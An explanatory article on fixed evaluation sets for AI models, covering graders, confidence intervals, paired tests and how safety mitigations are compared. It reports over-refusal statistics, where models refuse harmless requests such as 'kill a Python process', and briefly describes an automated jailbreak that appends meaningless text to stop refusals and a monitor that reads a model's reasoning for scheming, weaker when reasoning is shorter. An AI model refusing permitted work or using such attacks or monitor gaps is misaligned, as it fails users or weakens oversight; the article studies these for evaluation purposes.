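# Fixed evaluation sets for AI models: comparing mitigations, tracking progress across versions, and the risk of overfitting

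## What is a fixed evaluation set, and what is it for?

A fixed evaluation set is a collection of test items that stays the same while the AI systems under test change. A developer scores a model on the set, alters the model or builds a new one, and then scores the result on the same set. Because the items are the same both times, the developer has some reason to attribute a difference in score to the system rather than to an easier or harder test. Researchers usually call a published set a benchmark, and companies also keep private sets. Some sets measure capability, such as answering physics questions, and others measure safety, such as whether a model refuses to help build a bomb. In safety testing, developers often compare mitigations, which are measures meant to reduce a harmful or faulty behaviour. Examples include a round of safety training, a filter, or an instruction to the model.

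### Items, graders, harnesses and scores

An item is one test case, consisting of a prompt, question, conversation or task and the rule for scoring it. The grader is whatever applies that rule. An answer key is enough for multiple-choice questions, and a program can grade a programming task by running the model's code. Free text is harder to grade because a model can word the same correct answer in many ways. The best automatic tools for telling whether two sentences mean the same thing are language models, so developers often use a second model as the grader. The harness is the software and settings used to run a model on the items, including the surrounding prompts, the tools the model may use, its budget and the number of retries.

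The score is usually an average over the items. In safety testing, it tends to be a simple pass rate. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or wholly on the proportion of yes-or-no results.

OpenAI's test for disallowed content is a good example of the whole arrangement. When the company released its model GPT-4.5, OpenAI (2025) published a system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, with scores for GPT-4.5 and two earlier models, GPT-4o and o1. The text items came in four groups:

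- a standard set of harmful and harmless requests
- a harder "challenging" set
- toxic conversations from WildChat, a public corpus of a million ChatGPT conversations
- XSTest, whose harmless prompts look dangerous at first glance (one asks how to kill a Python process, which just means stopping a computer program)

Another set combined text with images. An automatic grader scored the replies on two measures, and higher is better on both. The not_unsafe score is the share of replies that contain nothing OpenAI's policy forbids, and the not_overrefuse score is the share of harmless requests that the model complied with.

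| Test set | Measure | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | not_unsafe | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Standard | not_overrefuse | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Challenging | not_unsafe | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| WildChat | not_unsafe | 0.98 | 0.945 | 0.98 |
| XSTest | not_overrefuse | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Text and images | not_unsafe | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Text and images | not_overrefuse | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.96 |

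The last two rows show why OpenAI needs both measures. On text with images, GPT-4.5 scored 0.99 for safety, the same as GPT-4o and higher than o1. It also refused more than two thirds of the harmless requests, a fault called over-refusal. o1 scored 0.03 lower on safety but complied with 96% of the harmless requests. The safety measure alone would have ranked o1 last and given a perfect score to a model that refused everything.

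### What a score estimates

Developers care about these prompts only as a sample. They want to know how the model will handle the requests users will actually send, which nobody can list in advance. NIST's *New Report* (2026), an announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Two models may differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because the choice of questions adds its own uncertainty.

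A model's score on a sample of items is a fair estimate of its performance on the whole population if the tester draws a fresh random sample and the model has had no contact with it. Hardt and Recht (2021) set out this textbook case in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*. The score is then right on average, and its likely error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so a hundred times as many items cut the error to about a tenth. Scores on small sets are therefore less reliable. In its system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI pointed out that one category of the standard set held only 30 prompts, and two failures were enough to lower o4-mini's score to 0.93.

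Safety sets are often deliberately unrepresentative of ordinary use. OpenAI built its newer set, the Production Benchmarks, around conversations that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that error rates there do not represent ordinary traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed 1.8% of the items in a category that combines hate and harassment. When OpenAI had the same model answer a broad sample of real past conversations, it estimated 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 conversation turns. The first rate is about two hundred times the second, although the two categories do not quite match. A deliberately hard set can still help to rank models, but it can't be used to estimate how often a model will misbehave in use.

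### What has to stay fixed

Comparing scores on a fixed evaluation set requires keeping the test method and the grader the same, as well as the items. HarmBench, for example, is a widely used test of whether models refuse harmful requests. The original version wraps the requests in 16 attack methods and has a classifier built on the Llama 2 model judge the replies, according to AIMS's *HarmBench*, a catalogue page from a Stanford lab. A second version, on Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard, gives each request to the model directly and uses a different grader. Both produce "HarmBench scores", but the two should not be compared directly.

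In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues tested nine models on plain HarmBench prompts and then on versions altered by an automated attack. The attack adds text that means nothing to a human reader but can stop a model from refusing. Scores fell by about 26% on average, but the size of the drop varied between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 0.981 to 0.879 and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 0.633 to 0.281, while GPT-4o mini rose from fourth place to second. The models were the same in both runs, so the change in prompts alone reordered the ranking.

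The choice of grader can also change a score. Kaiyom and colleagues tried several models as judges of replies from DBRX Instruct, one of the weakest performers on HarmBench. GPT-4o graded every reply, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded only 72.8% of them, often because it refused to grade harmful text. The ungraded replies would presumably be the worst ones, in which case leaving them out would make DBRX Instruct look safer than it is.

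The grader in a safety test also applies a policy. In OpenAI's measure, "unsafe" means "against OpenAI's rules", and those rules change. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that readers should not generally compare its scores with those in older cards, because policies, graders and datasets all evolve. By then OpenAI had renamed the measure "safe completion rate" and widened it to cover a model's actions as well as its words. It had also replaced a standard test set, on which recent models scored too well, with the Production Benchmarks.

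### Three uses

The simplest use of a fixed evaluation set is diagnosis, in which a developer runs the set and reads the failures, looking for a pattern or a single serious lapse. SimpleSafetyTests, one of the five tests in HELM Safety, consists of 100 blatantly harmful prompts. Llama 3 70B-Chat and GPT-4 Turbo refused all of them except one, a request for an email persuading strangers to hand over their money. That failure would barely change the average score, but a developer who reads the item can see what to fix. Diagnosis works only if some item in the set exposes the defect and the grader is right. The grading is worth checking before anyone retrains a model. OpenAI traced a poor score for GPT-5.5 in one category to requests to translate disallowed text, and its policies allow such translations.

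Developers also use a fixed set to choose between mitigations. They run one model with and without a safety measure, or with two rival measures, and compare the results on the same items. This assumes that nothing else differs between the runs and that nobody designed either measure around those items. Published figures often don't meet the first condition. For example, OpenAI tests whether a coding model can finish its task without overwriting a user's data. It had tested and deployed earlier models with extra cautionary prompts, but trained GPT-5.6 to work without them. The avoidance score was 0.88 for GPT-5.5 and 0.83 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the model changed as well as the prompts, the drop can't be attributed to removing the prompts alone.

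Tracking versions extends the comparison over a longer period. OpenAI's table for GPT-5.6 compares seven models on the Production Benchmarks, and scores in most categories are roughly steady. OpenAI names gore as the exception, where the score falls from 0.877 for GPT-5.2 Thinking to 0.831 and 0.800 for the next two models listed, and is 0.708 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing versions this way assumes that the test conditions stayed the same, that the items can still distinguish good models from better ones, and that later models did not learn the items.

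### Training, tuning and test data

That last assumption is as old as machine learning, and the standard way to protect it is to divide the data. Training data are the examples a model learns from. Developers use tuning data (called validation data in textbooks) to compare versions and settings before they choose, and test data to calculate the figure they finally report. A held-out set is any portion that developers keep out of both training and tuning and use only to estimate performance on new cases.

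Training data is kept separate from the rest because a model can memorise its examples, and a high score on them may reflect only that. Tuning causes a subtler problem. Suppose a developer has twenty versions of a model, each of which would answer 80% of all possible questions correctly, and scores every version on the same 100 questions. Chance will typically move each score about four points up or down. If these variations are independent across versions, the best of the twenty scores will typically be 87% or 88%. The developer keeps that version and reports its score, but it is no better than the other nineteen and would average 80% on fresh questions.

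In a 1973 textbook passage that Hardt and Recht quote, Richard Duda and Peter Hart called this error "training on the testing data" and remarked that it often goes unnoticed until somebody collects new samples. A later textbook recommends keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. Researchers are far less strict in practice, and often run tens of thousands of evaluations on a popular test set. Competitions have a workable compromise. For the Netflix Prize, which ran from 2006 to 2009, Netflix held back about three million film ratings, used half for a running leaderboard and decided the winner on the other half.

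How the data is divided between training and testing also affects what a test measures. In 1959 Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky of Bell Labs scanned 1,800 handwritten letters and digits from 50 people, creating what Hardt and Recht regard as the first machine learning benchmark. Woody Bledsoe of Sandia Labs trained his program on 40 of the writers and tested it on the other ten, so his test measured how well the program read the handwriting of new people, not just new characters from the same people. OpenAI similarly tested GPT-6 Astra on a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a model into answering requests it would normally refuse. Attacker models wrote the prompts, and half of them came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. If every prompt had come from the attackers used in training, a high score might only have shown that the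 model had learned their style.

### From shared tasks to system cards

Perhaps twenty laboratories at most received Highleyman's punch cards by post, but the cards made it possible for the first time to compare different researchers' results directly. Chao Kong Chow, at the Burroughs Corporation, used the same division of the writers as Bledsoe and got an error rate of 41.7%, where Bledsoe had got about 60%.

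Fixed evaluation sets took hold in the 1980s, as much for financial as for scientific reasons. Funders had grown wary of AI research that promised more than it delivered, and Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, the US military's research agency, proposed stricter evaluation in response. He enlisted NIST to create and curate shared speech data and judged the projects in his programme by their results on it. TIMIT, a product of the 1986 speech programme, was released on CD-ROM in December 1988 with 6,300 recorded sentences from 630 speakers, already divided into training and test portions. Funders could now follow progress from year to year, and researchers changed how they worked. Kenneth Church, who works on speech and language, recalls that people who had objected to being tested twice a year "began to evaluate themselves every hour".

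Other fields followed. The University of California, Irvine, started a public repository of datasets in 1987, the MNIST handwritten digits came out in 1998, and the yearly ImageNet competition in image recognition began in 2010. A neural network won the 2012 competition by a clear margin, which helped set off the present wave of deep learning.

Today's system cards use the same method without a neutral evaluator, since the developer often writes the items, supplies the grader and reports the result. HELM Safety was one attempt to restore a shared set of tests, in which Kaiyom and colleagues ran the same five tests on 24 models from about eight developers. They had reason to do this because, by an earlier count they cite, only 12 of the 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018 had been used in evaluations of leading models by March 2024. NIST has also returned to the field, and in January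 2026 it invited comments on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its draft guidance for running such tests. Later that year it started a programme that tests models on data they cannot have seen beforehand, beginning with models that handle both images and text, as described in PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

That kind of secrecy addresses only some of the ways comparisons on a fixed set can mislead. Test conditions can change between runs, so a score change caused by a new grader or prompt is wrongly attributed to the model. A test can saturate, meaning the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer reliably distinguishes them. Items or answers can leak to a model, in its training data or during the test, and the score then partly measures recall. Developers can also tune against the test, choosing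 data, settings or versions by their results on the same set they later report, so that the score rises without a matching gain on new cases.

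## How does one test set reveal defects and show which mitigation works better?

A drop in the total score shows that a model got worse, but not where or why. To find the cause, a developer breaks the total down by category, reads the failures, forms a hypothesis about what they have in common, and writes new items to test it. To choose between mitigations, the developer uses the same item-by-item records and changes only one thing between runs.

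### Finding the defect behind a score

HealthBench is a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations, each with its own rubric for grading a model's reply. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) compares that model with its predecessor on the full set, on a Hard version, and on a Consensus version that uses agreed criteria.

| Measure | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Full set | 63.3% | 62.6% |
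| Hard version | 42.0% | 40.1% |
| Consensus version | 94.5% | 96.6% |
| Average answer length (characters) | 2,676 | 3,311 |

The total fell by less than a point because gains in some conversations offset losses in others. The Hard score fell by about two points, while the Consensus score rose by about two. On the consensus criteria, OpenAI found that GPT-5.4 asks for context much less often than GPT-5.2 did. The newer model is more precise when the user has supplied the information it needs, and it gives simpler answers when those are enough. It does worse when important information may be missing. A developer who saw only the total might have ignored the drop, or added medical training data, which would do little for a model that needs to ask more questions.

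GPT-5.4's answers were also about 24% longer. A longer answer has more chances to satisfy a rubric, so this may have raised the model's scores and hidden a larger decline. A developer could check by giving both models the same length limit.

The last step is to isolate the suspected cause. To test whether a model fails to ask for information it needs, a developer could write pairs of conversations that differ in a single fact. For example, a parent asks about a dose of medicine in both conversations but gives the child's weight in only one. A model with the suspected defect answers both straight away. If it gets the dose wrong even when it has the weight, the problem is its medical knowledge, and the hypothesis needs revising.

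Breaking results down by category can mislead when the categories contain different mixtures of items. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) compared how 21 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) treated prompts about different social groups. If the prompts about one group are more often toxic, a model will refuse more of them even if the group itself has no effect on its refusals. The paper therefore recalculated the refusal rates as though every group had the same share of toxic prompts, which changed some rates by as much as 2.16 percentage points. Its breakdown of harmful replies still showed large gaps. Airavata, an Indian model, gave harmful replies to 4.22% of the toxic prompts in one test set, but to 8.99% of those about mental disability.

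Sometimes the failures point to a fault in the test. OpenAI measures how well a second model, the monitor, can detect misbehaviour by reading GPT-5.4's written reasoning, and the overall result was somewhat lower than for GPT-5 Thinking. Scores fell substantially in two groups of tests. One was Memory, and the other was a group of three tests in which the whole drop came from one test, Anti-Scheming. OpenAI reviewed the monitor's wrong verdicts by hand and found that it had often flagged behaviour as broadly suspicious when the answer grader was checking for one specific failure. OpenAI concluded that the drop probably had more to do with the test than with the model, and it will leave Anti-Scheming and Memory out of future system cards until it has repaired them.

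That may be right, but a developer has an obvious interest in blaming the test. The same results also suggest another explanation, because GPT-5.4's reasoning was much shorter on exactly these two tests, and OpenAI finds that monitors generally do better with longer reasoning.

### Matched prompts

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built XSTest, the set of harmless but alarming-looking prompts in OpenAI's table for GPT-4.5, to test their suspicion that models were refusing harmless requests because of individual words. They wrote 250 safe prompts, 25 for each of ten types, including words with two meanings, figures of speech and violent acts in video games. They then edited each prompt as little as possible to make it unsafe, so that "kill a Python process" became "kill a person". This produced 200 unsafe prompts, since some serve as the contrast for two safe ones. If a model refuses both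 prompts in a pair, it's probably reacting to the words they share.

With its original system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts. These included 24 of the 25 that put violent words in a safe context, such as one about killing someone in the video game *Call of Duty*, but only three of the 25 about public figures and institutions. Llama 2 also refused essentially all the unsafe prompts, so a test made only of those would not have revealed this defect. GPT-4's problem was much narrower, as 13 of its 16 full refusals concerned the private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number. Röttger and colleagues call the fault lexical overfitting and suspect that words like "killing" appeared mostly in unsafe examples during safety training. They couldn't confirm this because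 Meta had not published the training data.

Newer sets apply the same idea to specialist work. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 groups of three protein-design requests in which the task stays the same but the target becomes more dangerous. One group asks for a molecule that binds to a human protein, then to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, and then to a bacterial toxin on the US government's list of dangerous agents. The researchers checked that prompt length did not differ significantly between risk levels and that no technical term appeared at only one level. The requests are less closely matched than those in XSTest, though, because the wording, the software named and the required binding strength also vary in that example.

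Refusal rates on these prompts ranged from under 1% to about 95% across 19 models. Weidener and colleagues subtracted each model's refusal rate on the benign prompts from its rate on the most dangerous level to separate caution from judgment. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores zero. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, although six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions without getting better at detecting the dangerous requests. The measure assumes that models should refuse those requests, which is debatable because the prompts present them as legitimate research. The researchers also wrote 15 prompts without that justification, and Opus 4.7 and its predecessors refused them every time.

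### Comparing mitigations as an experiment

The cleanest way to test a mitigation is to compare the same model with and without it, changing nothing else. Röttger and colleagues did this with Mistral-7B, a small open model, and a system prompt telling it to behave safely. The model fully answered 128 of 200 unsafe requests without the prompt and seven with it. But the number of safe requests it refused, fully or in part, rose from four to 47 out of 250. Since nothing else changed, the prompt must account for both effects. The company Mistral had introduced the prompt shortly after the researchers sent it the model's failures on these same unsafe requests, so the benefit may be smaller on new ones.

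The estimated benefit also depends on the grader. Three of the researchers labelled the replies by hand, and by their count, full refusals of unsafe requests rose from 23.5% to 87.5%, a gain of 64 points. The gain was 59.5 points when measured by a simple program that looked for phrases such as "I cannot", and 41 when measured by GPT-4. All three methods showed that the safety prompt helped. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page offers all 2,250 gradings, covering 450 prompts and five model configurations, so anyone can check them.

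Small differences in the harness can outweigh the effect of a mitigation. Weidener and colleagues tested five models on 36 of their requests, using four alternative system prompts. Refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Anthropic models, but by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the other three. If a developer reworded the system prompt while adding a filter, the new wording could account for most of the apparent improvement.

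Suppose a developer wants to compare two mitigations by sending 500 harmful prompts to a model and counting a failure whenever the user receives a harmful reply. The developer needs four runs: one with neither mitigation, one with each alone, and one with both.

| Mitigation | Failures out of 500 | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20% |
| Safety training | 40 | 8% |
| Filter | 25 | 5% |
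| Both | 20 | 4% |

The filter alone does better than the training alone, leaving 25 of the original 100 failures rather than 40, though the next section considers whether that gap could be chance. The result of combining them is more informative, because it shows that the two measures miss many of the same prompts. If they were independent, the filter would let through a quarter of the 40 failures that remain after training, leaving 10, but 20 remain.

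The item-by-item records show what each measure adds. Suppose the 20 prompts that still cause failures with both measures in place are the same 20 that got past each measure when it was used alone. Then another 20 got past the training but not the filter, five got past the filter but not the training, and either measure would have stopped the other 55. Safety training removes 60 failures when used alone, but only five when the filter is already in place. If the training is expensive or makes the model less helpful, the developer might reasonably skip it and study the 20 prompts that defeat both measures. If most of those prompts are in one language, for example, the developer might work on that language next.

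The developer still has to test safety training and the filter together, because their combined effect can't be worked out from the separate results. Safety training changes the model's replies, and a filter that catches an openly harmful answer may miss one that begins with a disclaimer.

### Harm and over-refusal

The filter in this example would look much worse if it also blocked 50 of 500 harmless requests while the safety training blocked only five. As with GPT-4.5, evaluators need an over-refusal score as well as a harm score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports both. The model responded safely to 99.78% of requests that violated Anthropic's policy, more than Claude Opus 4.1 (99.14%) or Claude Sonnet 4.5 (98.87%). But it also refused 0.23% of benign requests on sensitive topics, more than Opus 4.1 (0.13%) or Sonnet 4.5 (0.05%).

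The importance of these small percentages depends on how common each kind of request is. For every 10,000 violating requests, Opus 4.5 would give 64 fewer harmful replies than Opus 4.1. If harmless requests on the same topics were a hundred times as common, the same change of model would also cause about 1,000 extra refusals. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad the 64 replies would have been, which a pass rate doesn't measure. Anthropic also broke the refusals down and found that Opus 4.5, unlike other recent Claude models, refused more often when it had extra time to think. The increase came mostly from questions about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking, so the company can start with those topics when it tries to reduce refusals.

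Combining the results for safe and unsafe prompts into one number hides which kind of error a model makes. Kaiyom and colleagues gave each model a single XSTest score covering both kinds of prompt, then averaged it with the results of four other tests. If such a score is the share of the 450 prompts that a model handles correctly, a model that refuses 45 safe requests gets 90%, and so does one that answers 45 unsafe requests.

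A model can give few harmful replies without refusing many harmless prompts. Across 21 models, Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between safety and over-refusal (r = −0.032). On OR-Bench, a large set of borderline prompts, Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both measures, refusing 0.80% of harmless prompts and giving harmful replies to 0.16% of toxic ones. Airavata did badly on both, with 40.70% and 11.70%. The OR-Bench paper had earlier reported a positive correlation between safety and over-refusal across 32 models. Al Hasan and Biswas's sample of 21 is too small to rule out a moderate correlation in either direction.

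Neither result settles what happens when a developer adds a mitigation to one particular model, since the models compared differ in many other ways. Experiments on a single model are better evidence for that, and the Mistral safety prompt had a clear drawback. *OPIUM* reports another such experiment, in which the researchers altered the internal activity of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as it ran, using a "refusal vector" that pushes the model towards refusing. They compared this standard method with their own variant, which they designed to avoid refusing harmless requests.

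| Version of the model | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests fully answered |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 32.50% | 56.29% |
| Standard refusal vector | 14.06% | 38.36% |
| New variant | 27.50% | 61.32% |

The variant in *OPIUM* (2026) improves on the unmodified model on both measures, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. But it loses most of the protection that the standard vector provides. Neither method is better outright, so a developer has to decide how much over-refusal to accept.

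A developer can make that decision explicit by setting a limit. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) compares methods on six models and treats any method as unusable if it refuses more than 10% of harmless prompts. Two rival methods blocked more harmful requests in several cases, but only by exceeding the limit. A limit makes methods easier to rank, but a different one can change which method ranks first, so the developer should choose the limit before seeing the results.

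Over-refusal scores also depend heavily on which harmless prompts the set contains. The unmodified Qwen model in the *OPIUM* experiment fully answered little more than half of the harmless prompts because they came from FalseReject, a test set designed to provoke mistaken refusals. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the open-weight model Beam was less willing than its rivals to answer harmless requests on safety-related topics. But on 100,000 prompts drawn at random from WildChat, it refused only 2.3%, compared with 4.3% for GPT-OSS-120B and 2.7% for Nemotron 3 Ultra. Beam's extra caution seems to be confined to sensitive topics.

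Harm scores can also depend on which model grades the replies. Al Hasan and Biswas had two different models grade every reply. Across the models tested, the graders' scores correlated almost perfectly for over-refusal (r = 0.990) but much less for harmful replies (r = 0.356). On one set of toxic prompts, one grader marked 0.11% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies as harmful, and the other marked 1.12%. The graders differed mainly over replies that mixed help with disclaimers, so a mitigation that turns openly harmful answers into hedged ones could score well with one grader and badly with another.

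### Reporting results before and after mitigation

Outsiders can judge a mitigation only if the developer publishes results both with and without it. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that developers should be required to do so. The researchers work at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation. They define a pre-mitigation model as one that refuses nothing and is at least as capable as the released version. Testing it gives an idea of the harm someone could do after getting around the safeguards or stealing the model. Testing the released version shows how well the safeguards work for ordinary access. Different combinations of results call for different responses:

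| Before mitigation | Released model refuses dangerous requests | Released model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous capability | Probably safe, even with open weights | May be safe now, but needs better safeguards before a stronger model arrives |
| Dangerous capability | May be safe with restricted access and good security | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

Bowen and colleagues reviewed company practice in early 2025 and found that few developers reported test results both with and without safety mitigations. OpenAI had done so for o1. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 for dangerous capabilities but had not defined the term, and Google had reported results only for the finished Gemini 1.5. Meta described some of its cybersecurity tests as "without guardrails", but the models still refused some requests.

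The researchers had no access to pre-mitigation models, so they instead measured knowledge using about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that models rarely refuse. They measured compliance using 39 openly dangerous versions of those questions. GPT-4o and o1 had similar knowledge, answering 70–75% of the questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with no more than 15%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied about as rarely as o1 but knew less, scoring 55% and 45%. Compliance rates alone would have grouped o1 with two models that could do less damage if their safeguards failed. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), a shorter version of the argument, the same researchers stress that their thresholds for sorting the models were arbitrary. The demonstration also compares different models, so it can't show how much any company's mitigation achieved.

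Bowen and colleagues argue for running both tests, even if one already supports a sound argument for safety by showing that a model lacks dangerous capabilities or reliably refuses to use them. The results, in their view, should also guide preparation for stronger models and for the failure of safeguards. They accept that a version that refuses nothing would be worth stealing, but think strict access controls can manage the risk. They would also let companies give sensitive details to government agencies and publish only whether a model had crossed a set threshold.

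The "before" model may not exist. Many developers train a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests at the same time, so they have to build a separate "helpful-only" version for testing. If that version differs from the released model in more than its refusals, the comparison no longer isolates the effect of the mitigation.

More recent system cards meet part of the demand. Anthropic tested several helpful-only versions of Claude Opus 4.5 alongside versions with safety training, but for its capability assessment it combined the scores achieved by any of them. This is a cautious way to estimate what the model could do if misused, but it doesn't show how much the safety training reduced the danger. OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's outputs would comply with its harassment policy. That estimate includes the effect of the model's own safety training but not of the other safeguards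 around it. To measure what each safeguard contributes, OpenAI would need to run the same prompts with and without it, as in the 500-prompt example.

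## How large must a difference in scores be before it counts?

In the 500-prompt example, safety training failed on 40 prompts and the filter on 25, a gap of 3 percentage points. Another 500 prompts of the same kind might have given a gap of 5 points, or none. Before choosing the filter, the developer needs to know how much the gap would vary by chance with the choice of prompts. The standard error is the typical size of this variation. By convention, researchers count a gap as real if it is at least about twice its standard error. The number of points required varies between comparisons, because the standard error depends on how many items the set contains, how much the two systems' failures overlap, and whether the items are independent of each other.

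### The standard error of one score

Score each prompt 1 if the mitigation fails and 0 if it works, and let p be the true failure rate across all prompts of this kind. A single score differs from p by 1 − p with probability p, and by p with probability 1 − p. Its variance, the average squared distance from p, is therefore p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Variances of independent scores add, so the number of failures in n prompts has a variance of np(1 − p). Dividing that number by n gives the failure rate, and divides the variance by n². The standard error is the square root of the result:

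standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The true rate p is unknown, so the developer uses the observed rate instead. That gives a standard error of 1.213 percentage points for the safety training (8% of 500) and 0.975 points for the filter (5%). In about 95% of samples, the observed rate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true one, so the training's 95% confidence interval runs from 5.6% to 10.4%.

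AI developers have often published scores without such an interval. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024), who works at Anthropic, urged them to report the standard error and number of questions with every score. Miller relies on the standard assumption that the questions are a random sample of a larger population.

### Comparing two scores on the same items

Suppose first that the developer had tested the two mitigations on separate sets of 500 prompts. The errors would be independent, so their variances would add, and the gap would have a standard error of √(1.213² + 0.975²), or about 1.56 points. The gap divided by its standard error, called z, would be about 1.9, just short of 1.96, so the developer couldn't rule out chance.

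But both mitigations faced the same prompts, and the item-by-item records hold more information than the two totals:

| | Filter works | Filter fails |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training works | 455 | 5 |
| Safety training fails | 20 | 20 |

For each prompt, record +1 if only the training fails, −1 if only the filter fails, and 0 if they do equally well or badly. The average is (20 − 5)/500 = 0.03, the same 3-point gap. The average square is 25/500 = 0.05, because 25 prompts contribute 1 each. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average: 0.05 − 0.03² = 0.0491. Dividing by 500 and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 0.99 points, and z rises to about 3.0. In general, if b items defeat only the first system and c items only the second:

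standard error of the gap = √([(b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²]/n)

The improvement comes from the 20 prompts that defeat both mitigations. A sample with more prompts like these would raise both failure rates without changing the gap between them. The paired formula removes this shared variation, which the unpaired formula includes as uncertainty about the gap. With separate sets, the developer would need about 1,230 prompts for each mitigation to get the same precision.

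Pairing helps only when the two systems tend to fail on the same items. If the 40 failures and the 25 had not overlapped, the paired standard error would have been 1.61 points, slightly larger than the unpaired one. In practice, questions that are hard for one model are usually somewhat harder for others too. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that models with similar overall accuracy also perform similarly on individual questions. Miller calls the gain in precision "free" and recommends the paired calculation wherever the records allow it.

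McNemar's test uses only the items on which the two systems differ. If the mitigations were equally good, each of those 25 prompts would be equally likely to get past either one. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5, in either direction, would then be about 0.004. This probability is called the p-value. Researchers often replace the exact calculation with an approximation when there are 25 or more disagreements, a convention that *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) follows. The invented case has exactly 25, and the approximation gives nearly the same p-value, 0.005.

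A developer who only wants to know whether an update has made a model worse can use a one-sided test. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) describes one that compares the number of items only the new version gets wrong with the number only the old version gets wrong. The test can also add up these counts across several tasks, which may make small losses detectable when combined.

### Planning the size of a set

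The same formula can be run backwards to find how many items a comparison needs. Suppose a developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of δ, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no gap. If v is the variance of the item-by-item differences, Miller's formula for a single answer per question comes to:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v/δ²

With v = 1/9, which Miller considers reasonable, detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions. This is the basis for the advice that new tests should contain at least 1,000. The mitigation example needs only about 430, because the two measures agree on 95% of the prompts and v is just 0.049. But the number of prompts needed grows with the square of the precision. To detect a 1-point gap with the same amount of disagreement, the developer would need about 3,900.

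Miller uses two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought, to show the danger of ignoring sample size. Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points on HumanEval, a coding test with only 164 questions, and by 2.7 on MGSM, a set of school maths questions in several languages. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on MATH, a harder maths test with 5,000 questions. The paired standard error is 2.1 points on HumanEval, 1.7 on MGSM and 0.7 on MATH, so chance could easily explain both of Dreadnought's leads but not Galleon's, even though Galleon's is the smallest.

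### Related items

MGSM has 2,500 questions, yet its standard error is more than twice that of MATH, because the set consists of 250 questions, each in ten languages. A model that can't solve a problem in French will probably fail in German too, so ten translations provide much less information than ten separate problems. To allow for such groups of related questions, called clusters, Miller adds a term for how much scores within each cluster vary together. On DROP, where many questions concern the same passage of text, this adjustment raised the standard error for an Anthropic model from 0.44 to 1.34. On RACE-H, another reading test, the increase was only 10%.

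If each source supplies V items and the scores of items from the same source have a correlation of ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of about √(1 + (V − 1)ρ). Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect on GSM-Symbolic, a set of maths problems made by filling templates with different names and numbers. A small maths model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation between draws of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals, which ignore the shared templates, contained the right score only 51% of the time.

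Safety sets are at least as exposed, since one dangerous request is easy to reword many times. If the 500 prompts in the mitigation example were 50 requests in ten wordings each, and the item-by-item differences were correlated at 0.3 within each request, the standard error would grow from 0.99 to about 1.9 points. That would lower z to about 1.6, and the filter's lead would no longer count.

### Repeated answers

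Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports how often refusal decisions flipped when researchers repeated a prompt. The rate was 19.4% at temperature 1.0, which leaves the usual randomness in place, and still 7.8% at temperature 0, which is meant to remove it. The paper recommends at least three answers per prompt for benchmarks and ten or more for deployment decisions.

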